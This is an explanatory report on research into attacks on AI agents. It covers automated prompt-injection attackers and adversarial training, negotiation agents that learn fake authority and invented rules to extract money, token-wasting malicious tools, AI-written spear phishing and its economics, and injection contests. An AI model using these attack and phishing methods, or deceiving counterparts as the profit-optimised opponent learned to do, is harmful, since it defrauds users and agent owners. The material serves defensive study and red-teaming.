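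As in the jailbreak experiments, the attacking model's safety training interfered with its attacks. GPT-5-mini at first refused or returned nothing in about 47% of searches, and in some injections it warned the target that they were attacks. New instructions reduced the failure rate to about 23%.

Small open-weight models are also poor substitutes for the best commercial models when developing attacks. On pairings where the gradient attack had worked on Qwen3-4B, the same injections succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models. Hofer and colleagues didn't test whether TAP's more readable injections transfer any better.

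Search has improved since then. *AutoPI* (2026) reports a 68% success rate across AgentDojo's four areas, using a method that chooses among known techniques and needs no training. Each attempt takes 0.6 processor-seconds, so at $1 per processor-hour, a dollar would pay for about 6,000 attempts. *AutoPI* also notes that the developers of a trained competitor with a high success rate never reported what the training cost. Without that figure, nobody can calculate how many targets would justify the training.

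### OpenAI's discover-and-patch loop

In December 2025, OpenAI described an automated attacker for its Atlas browser agent that tries out attacks in a simulation and sees the agent's hidden reasoning. The attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated red-teaming had found simple failures such as a single unwanted action. In a demonstration, a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the inbox led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

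When the attacker finds a new class of injections, OpenAI trains the agent to resist them, a method called *adversarial training*. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model. It can use the same process on techniques from real attacks. OpenAI says this loop can make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". But the announcement included no success rates, training budget or repair times, so outsiders could not check the claim.

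*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a much larger successor, in which an attacker and a varied group of defending models train against each other. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. In early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different weaknesses gave the attacker an incentive to learn the weaknesses of each.

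OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the public prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for people. In late 2025, people had still done better than an automated search. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After rehearsing on a simulation, it got the live agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. This is good evidence that rehearsal works when the simulation closely matches the target, even if attacks developed on a small open-weight model don't carry over to GPT-5.

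OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. In the contest replica, GPT-Red then succeeded on fewer than 4% of attempts. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 84%, which is a share of scenarios, not attempts. The often-quoted failure rate of 0.05% is for messages in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, so it is weak evidence about instructions hidden in outside material.

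Attackers succeeded more often in harder tests. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they also held back whole types of task. Depending on the test, between 11% and just under 50% of these attacks succeeded. Real products have additional safeguards that these tests left out.

One family of user-typed attacks provides a rough check of the claim about costs. Its success rate fell from at least 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so if attempts cost the same, each success costs at least 9.5 times as much. At a cent per attempt, however, the cost of a success rises only from about one cent to a little over ten.

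### Testing defences against trained attackers

Trained attackers can also show which defences work. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained a separate attacker for each defended model. Activation consistency training gives a model the same request with and without an injection, and adjusts the model until its internal state just before answering is nearly the same in both cases. The study's alternative trains the model to give the same written output, including its reasoning, with and without the injection.

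The trained attackers broke all five undefended models nearly 100% of the time. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they succeeded 37% of the time against activation training and 57% against output training. If every attempt costs the same, activation training made each success about 2.7 times as expensive as on the undefended model, and output training about 1.7 times.

On one set of ready-made attacks, output training let through only 4.4% and activation training 29.6%. A firm that tested only with known attacks would have bought output training, which gave less protection against an attacker that adapts.

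Under adaptive attack, activation training did better than output training on four of the five models. On the fifth, Phi-4-reasoning, output training protected the model better but also made it worse at its ordinary tasks. Neither method gave much protection to Gemma-4-E4B-it. The injection tests used single exchanges, not agents with tools, so they don't show how much an agent's owner would gain.

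### When more attacks buy less protection

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported in November that agents given adversarial training on a bigger collection of successful attacks could be easier to hijack. The underlying study, *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), collected attacks with two trained attackers, PISmith and the earlier RL-Hammer.

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. He et al. then retrained Qwen3-4B on each set of injections and tested it against three new attacks on 40 other tasks. They repeated this with Llama-8B. They retrained each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by having it copy examples of correct behaviour.

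The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three attacks worked.

| Model and retraining method | After RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying examples | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-8B, copying examples | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's attacks gave worse protection in three of the four comparisons, but only one gap is large. For Llama-8B, PISmith's collection was only 7% bigger, so those comparisons hardly test whether size matters. For Qwen3-4B, it was 67% bigger, and it gave better protection in one comparison and worse in the other. These results are weak evidence that a bigger collection does harm, but better evidence that a defender can't judge the value of red-teaming by counting successful attacks.

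Retraining did not make the agents more vulnerable than they were at the start. Zorz points out that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded in them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. Even the worst retrained version resisted the attacks in 21 of those tasks.

He and colleagues suspect that the attackers kept finding the same few weaknesses. An attacker that finds a working technique can keep earning rewards by rewording it for new tasks. Both tools are meant to encourage variety, but they measure differences in the text, not in how the attack works.

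To check this, the researchers used a language model to sort the attacks by technique and grade, from 0 to 1, how well the known techniques explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in training. But since both collections added few new techniques, duplication doesn't fully explain why one protected the model better than the other.

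PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives the attacker an extra reward when it succeeds with a new technique. Its collection of attacks reached a score of about 0.6 on Qwen3-4B. Attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times then succeeded on at most four of the 40 tasks against each of the three models tested this way. PIPETTE also changes how the agent learns from the attacks, so variety may account for only part of the improvement.

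That second change helps keep the agent useful. Ordinary retraining cut the share of attack-free tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40% to between 15% and 30%, depending on the method and the collection. An owner would be left with more unfinished work every day, even if nobody attacked. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of attack-free tasks after it was hardened with PIPETTE, up from 62%.

### Who gains more

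An attacker can reuse one technique on every agent vulnerable to it, but a defender who pays for thousands of variations on that technique may fix only one weakness. In the formal testing-and-repair model, progress also depends on finding different families of weakness. A tool built to maximise successful attacks is therefore more useful to an attacker than to a defender, unless the defender also rewards variety, as PIPETTE and GPT-Red's group of defenders do in different ways.

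The benefit of the defender's inside access is harder to measure. Gradients added nothing in the experiments by Hofer and colleagues, but seeing how the target reacts clearly helps. In the contest replica, GPT-5.5 without training did about as well as people when it couldn't query the target, and much better when it could. But outsiders can also query a commercial agent. OpenAI plausibly gains a further advantage from seeing the target's hidden reasoning, but nobody has published a comparison that shows how much it adds.

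Large developers have a clearer advantage in computing power. Wallace and colleagues used roughly as much computing for GPT-Red as OpenAI used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models, but did not give the cost in dollars. If the run had cost $10 million, a criminal earning $2,000 per successful attack would need 5,000 successes to pay for a similar one. OpenAI can spread the cost over all its users, and it keeps GPT-Red internal, so criminals can't rent it.

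But attackers don't need to match that budget, because they can wait for the finished model and spend a few hundred dollars looking for remaining weaknesses. The published tests of GPT-5.6 mostly used GPT-Red's own attacks or known human ones, and neither kind shows how well a new attacker trained specifically against GPT-5.6 would do. Many published defences looked strong until Nasr and colleagues tested them with attacks adapted to each one.

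On the present evidence, the company that runs a closed, frequently updated model probably gains more from trained attackers than outsiders do, because it can find weaknesses before release. Outsiders have to practise on the live product, where their queries cost money and may reveal them. Outsiders probably gain more when a firm runs its agent on a small open-weight model, because anyone can download the same model, train against it in private for the price of a few hours' computing, and have a working injection before attacking the firm's agent.

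## Experiments: manipulating agents that bargain and spend

An agent that negotiates prices can lose a little or a lot, so the amount of money it gives away matters more than how often an attack works. When researchers let agents bargain, buy and sell, they can measure the attacker's gain in the same unit as the attacker's costs, which makes it easier to work out whether an attack is profitable.

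### An opponent that improves by profit alone

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to improve an opponent whose only feedback was its own profit. Nobody told it which tactics to try, and no judge labelled its messages as attacks. The opponent ran on GPT-5.2, and the search changed its instructions rather than the model itself, which reinforcement learning would change. In each round, the search wrote three variations on each of up to four sets of instructions, tried them in games against the same target, and kept the four most profitable. After five rounds, the opponent played 20 new games using the best set.

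The opponent played four games of at most ten turns each. The players could send messages as well as make offers. The amounts are treated as dollars here.

- In bargaining, two players divide $100, and each has a cost of $30. Without a deal, both get nothing.
- In an auction, two bidders each value an item at $30 and submit one sealed bid. The higher bidder wins and pays that bid.
- In a trade, the players agree on a price for something that costs the seller $40 and is worth $80 to the buyer.
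- In a public project, each player gains $70 if their contributions add up to at least $100.

The two agents split $100 and each has a cost of $30, so a deal leaves $40 of joint profit. Before the search, the attacker made $20 to $22 on average, about half the joint profit. Afterwards it made between $39 and $65, depending on the target. To make $65, the attacker must take $95 of the $100. The target then gets $5 and loses $25 on a deal it could have refused at no loss.

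| Target | Attacker's profit before the search | Attacker's profit after | Target's profit after | Target's profit with written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

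The attacker earned least from GPT-5.2, which walked away more often than the other targets but agreed to deals about as bad as theirs. The two players' profits add up to $26 on average. They would add up to $40 if every game had ended in a deal, so seven of the 20 games must have ended without one. In the other 13, the attacker averaged about $60 and GPT-5.2 lost about $20. Kimi-K2 reached a deal every time and lost only $2.40 on average.

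The search covered at most 60 sets of instructions. The paper doesn't report its cost, but if each set were tested in ten games at 10 cents a game, the search would cost $60. The extra profit was $19 to $45 per game, so the attacker would recover the cost within four games. By comparison, a trained prompt-injection attacker needed dozens of targets to beat the cheapest search. The cost is recovered faster in this bargaining example because the profit per game is so large. In real negotiations over a few dollars, the attacker would need more deals to recover it.

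Twenty games is enough to establish that the attacker gained, but not exactly how much. Against GPT-5.2, the 95% confidence interval for the attacker's average profit runs from about $25 to $53. (The paper labels its intervals as belonging to the gain, but they are centred on the average after the search.)

### The other three games

The attacker also earned more from every target in the other games. The table gives its average profit before and after the search.

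| Target | Auction | Trade | Public project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.2 → 29.2 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5 → 20.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

The joint profit from a trade is again $40, so five of the six targets lost money on average. GPT-OSS-120B did worst. In the public project, it paid the full $100 every time for a benefit of $70, while the attacker paid nothing.

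A bidder can't lose money in the auction by bidding too little, so the harm to the target is the profit it misses. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker made an average profit of $29.15 by winning the $30 item for less than a dollar. The target could usually have won the item, and made nearly all of that profit, by bidding two dollars.

Wang, Politi and colleagues grouped the opponent's messages by similarity to see what it had learned. Some of the tactics were ordinary bargaining, such as an extreme opening offer, a deadline or a question about the other side's lowest price. In others, the opponent claimed official authority, threatened penalties that didn't exist or misdescribed the rules of the game. According to the paper, the opponent did not rely mainly on jailbreaks or prompt injections. Several groups contain messages telling the target to ignore its instructions, which a filter might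 catch, but an invented budget limit would be much harder to detect.

### How much the written rules recovered

Wang, Politi and colleagues then had each target read its own worst games and summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, which they put at the top of its instructions. This requires no retraining. In bargaining, every target went from an average loss to an average profit (last column of the first table). Average profits also became positive in the trade and the public project. In the auction, the attacker no longer made $25 or more in any game.

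If nearly all the games before the search ended in a deal, the targets originally made $18 to $20 each. With the rules they made $1.60 to $9.30, recovering only 38% to 72% of what the search had cost them. The rules may have worked partly by making targets refuse more deals. An average of $7 could come from a $7 profit in every game, or from $20 in seven games and no deal in the other 13. An owner would want to know which, because an agent that refuses most deals isn't much use.

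These results come from games against the same attacker that produced the bad episodes. The paper mentions preliminary evidence that the rules mostly hold up against an attacker that searches again, with a minority of cases needing more rounds, but it gives no figures. The targets were fixed models with minimal instructions, and a real firm's agent might have price limits that these lacked. Owners can also train their agents to bargain, which would give an attacker a target that changes over time. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trains small models this way in six simulated settings.

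A limit enforced by ordinary code would have prevented the losses in the bargaining game, because no message could make the agent accept less than $30. An attacker could still persuade the agent to accept exactly $30, which would leave the attacker with the entire $40. To set the limit, the owner also has to know the agent's walk-away price, which is easy for a firm that knows its costs and harder for someone who wants "a nice hotel".

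### Markets with agents on both sides

A seller in a market can put a manipulative message in its listing once and have every customer's agent read it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated such a market for restaurants and contractors. Some businesses' descriptions contained fake credentials, fake popularity, scare stories about competitors, or either a basic or a stronger prompt injection.

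Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable, and prompt injections often redirected all their payments to the manipulative business. Ordinary advertising tricks also worked on them, with fake credentials and popularity especially effective on the two small models. A seller pays practically nothing to add a sentence to a listing, so even a modest effect on customers' agents would make these tricks profitable.

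All the models, including those that resisted lies, strongly favoured the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and the third offer's share was often close to zero. Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. A seller could therefore win customers by paying for a faster server, without deceiving anyone.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by only 4% with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues didn't test whether a seller could exploit this effect by flooding the market with listings, but listings cost little to generate.

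Later experiments used newer models and less familiar tricks. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) reduced the marketplace to one buyer and one seller of coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between benefited both. A language model wrote about 30,000 negotiating strategies, many of them absurd, inspired by 2,500 Wikipedia articles. When GPT-5 played 1,000 games against itself without these strategies, neither side took a loss. When the buyer used them, Gemini 2.5 Flash as the seller sold at a loss in 0.2% of negotiations, GPT-5 in 0.5% and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

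If each such sale saved the buyer $10, the strategies would be worth five cents per negotiation against GPT-5 and $1.71 against Qwen3-4B. Five cents might not cover the buyer's model fees. But those rates are averages over thousands of strategies, most of them useless, and a real attacker would keep the ones that worked. In the bargaining game, the closely related GPT-5.2 agreed to 13 deals in 20 games against an opponent selected for profit, at an average loss of $20. The games are different, but selection probably explains much of the gap.

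The two studies had different results for familiar tactics. Huang and colleagues found that models resisted extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. They attribute this to the many examples of these tactics in training data, and suspect that absurd strategies succeed because the models have never learned a response to them. Yet the opponent in Wang, Politi and colleagues' study used false authority and extreme offers and did very well. A search may find versions of familiar tactics that still work. Either way, a list of forbidden tactics based on human experience will be incomplete.

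Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents get a good price when nobody is cheating. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, bought a product from a seller that ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all the purchases went through, but the buyers captured almost none of the available gain. If the user would pay at most $100 and the seller would accept $60, the available gain is $40, and a buyer that captures almost none of it pays close to $100. Telling the agents to work hard for the user helped GPT-5.4 most, but only by 12% of the available gain, or about $5 in this example. Manipulative sellers did little further damage because the buyers were already giving up almost all of the gain.

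In the same benchmark, agents also arranged meetings for their users. They did reasonably well with honest counterparts, so manipulation could make their results worse. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted substantially worse meeting times when they were manipulated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that often refused to deal with manipulative counterparts.

Shopping agents still fall for crude tricks. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models made 6,156 shopping trips for Christmas presents and paid for a plainly fake deal on 37% of them. Only Claude Opus never fell for it. A seller might also exploit agents without making a false statement, simply by making its prices tedious to compare. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by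 Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University, in which agents with vague instructions were less likely to choose the lowest unit price when they had to pay to inspect product details.

### Running up the target's computing bill

An attacker can also make an agent waste money on its own computing. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a malicious tool that leads an agent through a long series of unnecessary steps before giving it the right answer. Because the result is correct, the user sees no sign of a problem until the bill arrives.

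The paper measures cost in output tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes and providers charge for. Across six models and two sets of tasks, the attack raised the average number of tokens per query by a factor of 66 to 658. The largest increase was on Mistral Large, from 87 tokens to 57,255. At $10 per million tokens, that raises the cost of a query from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. The most expensive queries were on Seed-32B, at 90 cents, although this was only 95 times the normal cost. On 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and task set, the attack produced the long series of steps and the agent still completed the task. Other jobs on the same computers ran at about half their normal speed.

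The attacker doesn't receive the wasted money, so the attack suits someone who wants to do damage, such as a competitor or a blackmailer. It is also slow, because at 57 cents a query, the victim's agents have to use the tool about 17,500 times to cost the victim $10,000.

A spending cap helps more against this attack than against the others because the damage is the spending. A cap of 5,000 tokens would limit the loss to 5 cents per query at the same price. The same cap wouldn't protect an agent that sells a $40 service for $20, because it can agree to that price in a few sentences. A cap on payments doesn't prevent bad deals either, because an agent that may spend $100 can still pay $100 for something worth $60.

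Zhou and colleagues found that caps did not stop the attack, which for most models used up whatever the cap allowed. The cap also has to leave room for the longest legitimate job. On a model that normally needs 87 tokens, a limit of 5,000 still lets the attacker raise the cost 57-fold. An owner could set a daily limit across all queries, but the attacker could then shut the agent down for the rest of the day by using up that limit. At 57 cents a query, a $100 limit would be gone after about 175 queries.

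Two safety classifiers and a check in which the model reviewed its own behaviour each flagged the attack less than 3% of the time, probably because the extra steps look like part of the task. The higher bill might be easier to notice, since at 1,000 queries a day on Mistral Large, the attack would raise the daily cost from under $1 to about $570. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's behaviour with its normal pattern but did not test this. Their experiments ran in a simulator with one tool per task, so the multiples might differ in real products.

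### Hard bargaining or manipulation?

Profit alone doesn't show whether an opponent manipulated the target or just negotiated hard. An opponent that takes $95 of the $100 by inventing a rule earns as much as one that honestly refuses to accept less. Wang, Politi and colleagues count any behaviour that reliably worsens the target's results as adversarial. This definition makes sense for the target's owner, who loses $25 either way, but it is less useful to a marketplace that has to decide which sellers to ban.

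A target that accepts a deal worse than walking away has made a mistake, but that doesn't prove anyone lied to it. A lie can also do harm without producing such a deal, for example by reducing the target's profit from $20 to $1. In the Microsoft product negotiations, honest and manipulative sellers got similar prices, so anyone who looked only at outcomes might conclude that the manipulation was harmless.

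Researchers can learn more by checking what the agents said and did. *BazaarBench* (2026) compares agents' claims with records of who owns an item, what condition it is in and what the agents have already promised. This can expose a false description whatever the price, but there is usually no record for checking a seller's "final offer" or a buyer's "strict budget". *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses 1,764 paired scenarios and a scripted opponent, so researchers can change one factor and measure its effect. Of the agreements its 17 models reached, 48% breached a duty to the user. An injected instruction was the most effective form of pressure on average, but not against nine of the models.

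Microsoft Research scored the target's conduct separately from the price it got. GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor deal in 95% of its purchases. In roughly 90% of theirs, the other three models bargained diligently but still got poor deals. These failures need different remedies, since instructions to check and counter every offer might help GPT-4.1 but would add little to what the other models already do.

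The distinction also matters to firms that don't intend to cheat. Wang, Politi and colleagues never told their opponent to deceive anyone, but it learned to do so because deception improved its results. A company that optimises a sales agent for profit could get the same result by accident. Its revenue figures would look excellent, and it would have to read the agent's messages to discover the deception.

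## Experiments with a person on one side: phishing trials and attack contests

Trials that send machine-written phishing emails to people, and contests in which people attack AI agents, help show how people compare with models as targets and as attackers. An experiment in which two language models haggle over $100 can't show this, because no person takes either role. In a few newer phishing experiments, an agent reads the email instead of a person.

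### Emails written by software

In spear phishing, the attacker researches each victim and tailors the message to that person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a program that did both the research and the writing. They tested it on 101 people, recruited mainly at universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing emails. In the group that got an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% in the group that got emails written by human experts. The program's emails also got 54% of recipients to click, and 56% when a person could correct the emails first.

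Each group had about 25 people, so the program's true click rate could have been 25 percentage points higher or lower than the experts'. The comparison was also uneven because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the program wrote a new one for each person. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), has the same click rates, so those results are older than its publication date.

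A much larger trial has since produced lower click rates. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted all 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Starting with only an email address, their program found public information for 52% of the staff, and 10.0% of these people clicked when it sent them personalized emails. A senior researcher, who had five minutes to research each of 100 other employees and two minutes to write, got 24.2% to click. Generic emails got about 4% to click, whether written by a person or a model.

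*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a third trial, in which 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California received 268 AI-written emails and 12 of them clicked.

| Trial | Recipients | AI-written emails | Human-written spear phishing | Generic emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues (2024) | 101, mostly from universities | 54% | 54% | 12% |
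| Heiding and Lermen (2025) | 108 older volunteers | 11% (4.5% per email) | not tested | not tested |
| Czybik and colleagues (2026) | 7,741 university employees | 10% | 24% | 4% |

The trial with older people had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they are easier to fool than anyone else, or whether AI made the emails more effective. It can't rank the models either. Emails from Meta's models got eight clicks out of 91 and those from DeepSeek got none out of 40, but getting none out of 40 would not be surprising even if the true click rate were 5%.

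The recipients also differed from real victims. The university had warned its employees about the phishing exercise, and the older volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which probably made both groups more careful. The 2024 participants had signed up to receive emails, which may have made them less careful. But only 60 of those 101 people showed any sign of activity within a week, so the click rate among people who read their email may have been higher.

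The human author's lead at the German university is weak evidence about how today's best models would perform. Czybik and colleagues chose open-weight models that an attacker could run privately, and did little tuning. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) had found AI-written emails at least as effective as those written by human communications professionals in tests on about 9,000 university employees. Those emails weren't tailored to individuals, so a person's skill at choosing which detail to use may have mattered less.

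Among employees with public information, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.7, although only some 600 of them received a generic email. These employees clicked on generic emails about 6% of the time. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation nearly triples the click rate, but part of that difference arises because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who clicked only 3% to 4% of the time.

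The program got about 12% of the people with short or medium-length profiles to click, but only 6% of those about whom it had the most information. The models may have used long profiles poorly. People with a large public presence may also get more phishing emails and be warier of them, although they clicked on generic emails about as often as the others.

### From clicks to money

None of these trials measured theft. Heiding and colleagues estimated profits by assuming that a successful fraud brings in $136, an industry figure, and that clicks lead to fraud as often as clicks in legitimate online marketing lead to sales. They put the cost of building the program at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time. Each email then costs five cents, plus a minute of labour that they price at the average Russian wage.

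The table shows their break-even points and how these would change if the click rate were 10%, as at the German university, and everything else stayed the same.

| Share of clicks that bring in money | Profit per email at 54% clicks | Emails needed to break even | Profit per email at 10% clicks | Emails needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.30 | 54,123 | −$0.06 | never |
| 2.35% | $1.58 | 10,213 | $0.18 | about 90,000 |
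| 7.9% | $5.64 | 2,859 | $0.93 | about 17,000 |

At the lower click rate in the middle row, the attacker has to reach nine times as many people before earning anything. In the top row, every email loses money. Removing the last minute of labour would turn that loss into a profit of three cents per email, but the attacker would then need half a million targets to pay for the program.

The share of clicks that bring in money matters as much as the click rate. That share is unmeasured, and persuasive writing may do little to raise it. An 85-year-old retired physician who clicked told the researchers about having recently fallen for a real phishing scam, but the bank had declined the transaction. Heiding and colleagues consider their profit estimates too high because they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money.

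### What automation made cheaper

Automation has made researching a target and writing the email almost free. Heiding and colleagues needed an average of 23 minutes to research a target by hand and 10 minutes to write the email, while their program did both for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues report a cost of three cents for automation and seven minutes of work for their human author. At $20 an hour, those seven minutes cost $2.33, which works out to $9.63 per click, compared with 30 cents for the automated attacker. Even at the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, a click would cost the human attacker $2.63.

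A person may still be the better choice for valuable targets, such as finance directors. Per 100 emails, the human author got 14 more clicks and cost $230 more, which pays off if a click is worth more than about $16. Under Heiding and colleagues' assumptions, an average click is worth $3.20, or $10.74 at the highest conversion rate, so automation is the better choice for ordinary targets. If better models close the gap in click rates, it will be the better choice for valuable targets too.

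Getting emails past spam filters still costs money, and the trials mostly avoided this problem. The German university exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter. In the 2024 trial, email programs blocked the ordinary scam email during testing, so the researchers kept rewriting it until it got through. They budgeted one cent per email for new sending addresses, assuming that each could send about 100 emails before filters blocked it. If filters had stopped nine out of ten emails, a click at the German university would have cost $3 instead of 30 cents. Better writing doesn't give an attacker a trusted address either, and the sender was the most common reason people in the 2024 trial gave for being suspicious.

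The follow-up conversation is a much larger expense in scams that take weeks. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone online and then steers them into a fake investment. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a person, and the other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers did so for the program and four for the person.

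The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, but real scammers have months of practice. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons. With only 22 volunteers, this is weak evidence that software is better than people at gaining trust, but it suggests that software can keep up a friendship with a victim for a week.

Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations. In one division of about 300 people, 87% used scripted chats to find victims and win their trust. The other 13% handled management, technology, money laundering and the final stage, in which specialists persuade the victim to invest. If software replaced all the chatting, the staff needed per victim would fall by a factor of at most 7.7. The saving in money would probably be smaller, because the workers software can replace are mostly trafficking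 victims, who cost their captors little. Insiders said in late 2024 and 2025 that such labour was still cheaper than paying for a model, though this may no longer be true.

### Contests with a simulated inbox

When the attackers are people, labour is again the main cost. For *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a two-phase public contest from December 2024 to April 2025. The 839 participants tried to plant an email that would make a simulated assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. They made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 distinct prompts.

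Fewer than 1% of the attempts in the first phase succeeded. To succeed, an attempt had to get the assistant to find the planted email and send the right message to the right address, without the defence detecting the attack. The defences flagged 88% of the about 24,400 attempts that got the assistant to produce the right message. Attacks that evaded the defences were less likely to get the assistant to do what the attacker wanted.

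Success rates per attempt can mislead in a contest, because a team may try one level thousands of times and then reuse the answer elsewhere. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted how many attempts a team made before its first success and what share of teams ever succeeded. The last column of the table covers a level where the attacker had to steal a figure from another email and the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini.

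| Defence | Average attempts before first success | Teams that solved the data-theft level |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 89 | 60% |
| Detector that reads the model's internal activity | 159 | 44% |
| Language model as judge | 506 | 32% |
| All defences together | not reported | 17% |

If an attempt takes two minutes and labour costs $20 an hour, beating the text classifier costs about $59 on average and beating the judge $337. The real costs are higher, because these averages leave out the teams that gave up. With an equally skilled program that cost one cent per attempt, the figures would be 89 cents and $5.06. In either case, the judge multiplies the attacker's cost by nearly six. A cost of $337 might deter a person who hopes to make $200, but $5.06 would hardly deter someone using the program.

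The defenders improved every defence for the second phase and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. But the second phase drew fewer participants than the first and about a quarter as many attempts, so some of the improvement may come from less effort by attackers.

Later attackers can also reuse the contestants' work for free. Abdelnabi and colleagues published the prompts to help defenders, and replayed attacks from the contest on models that hadn't been in it. The attacks got GPT-4o to take an unauthorised action 58% of the time and GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, 23% of the time. GPT-5 had failed at most 0.2% of the time in standard tests with fixed attacks. GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new prompts using techniques distilled from the successful ones, without feedback from the targets. These prompts worked on GPT-5.4-mini 18% of the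 time and on GPT-5.2 2% of the time. At a cent per prompt, a success against GPT-5.2 would cost 50 cents on average, although these tests didn't include the contest's screening.

### Attacks that hide themselves

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026 was harder for attackers in one way, because in most of the 41 scenarios the agent's final answer also had to conceal what the agent had done. A success took an average of 31 attempts overall, about 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 200 on Claude Opus 4.5. At two minutes per attempt and $20 an hour for the attacker's time, a success would cost about $8 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and $133 on Claude Opus 4.5.

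Contestants found at least one working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but on Opus in only 13. In the other 24, the cost of a successful attack on Opus is unknown and could be far above $133. Success rates varied less with the agent's type of work than with the model. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on agents that used tools such as email or payment services, 3.1% on agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% on coding agents.

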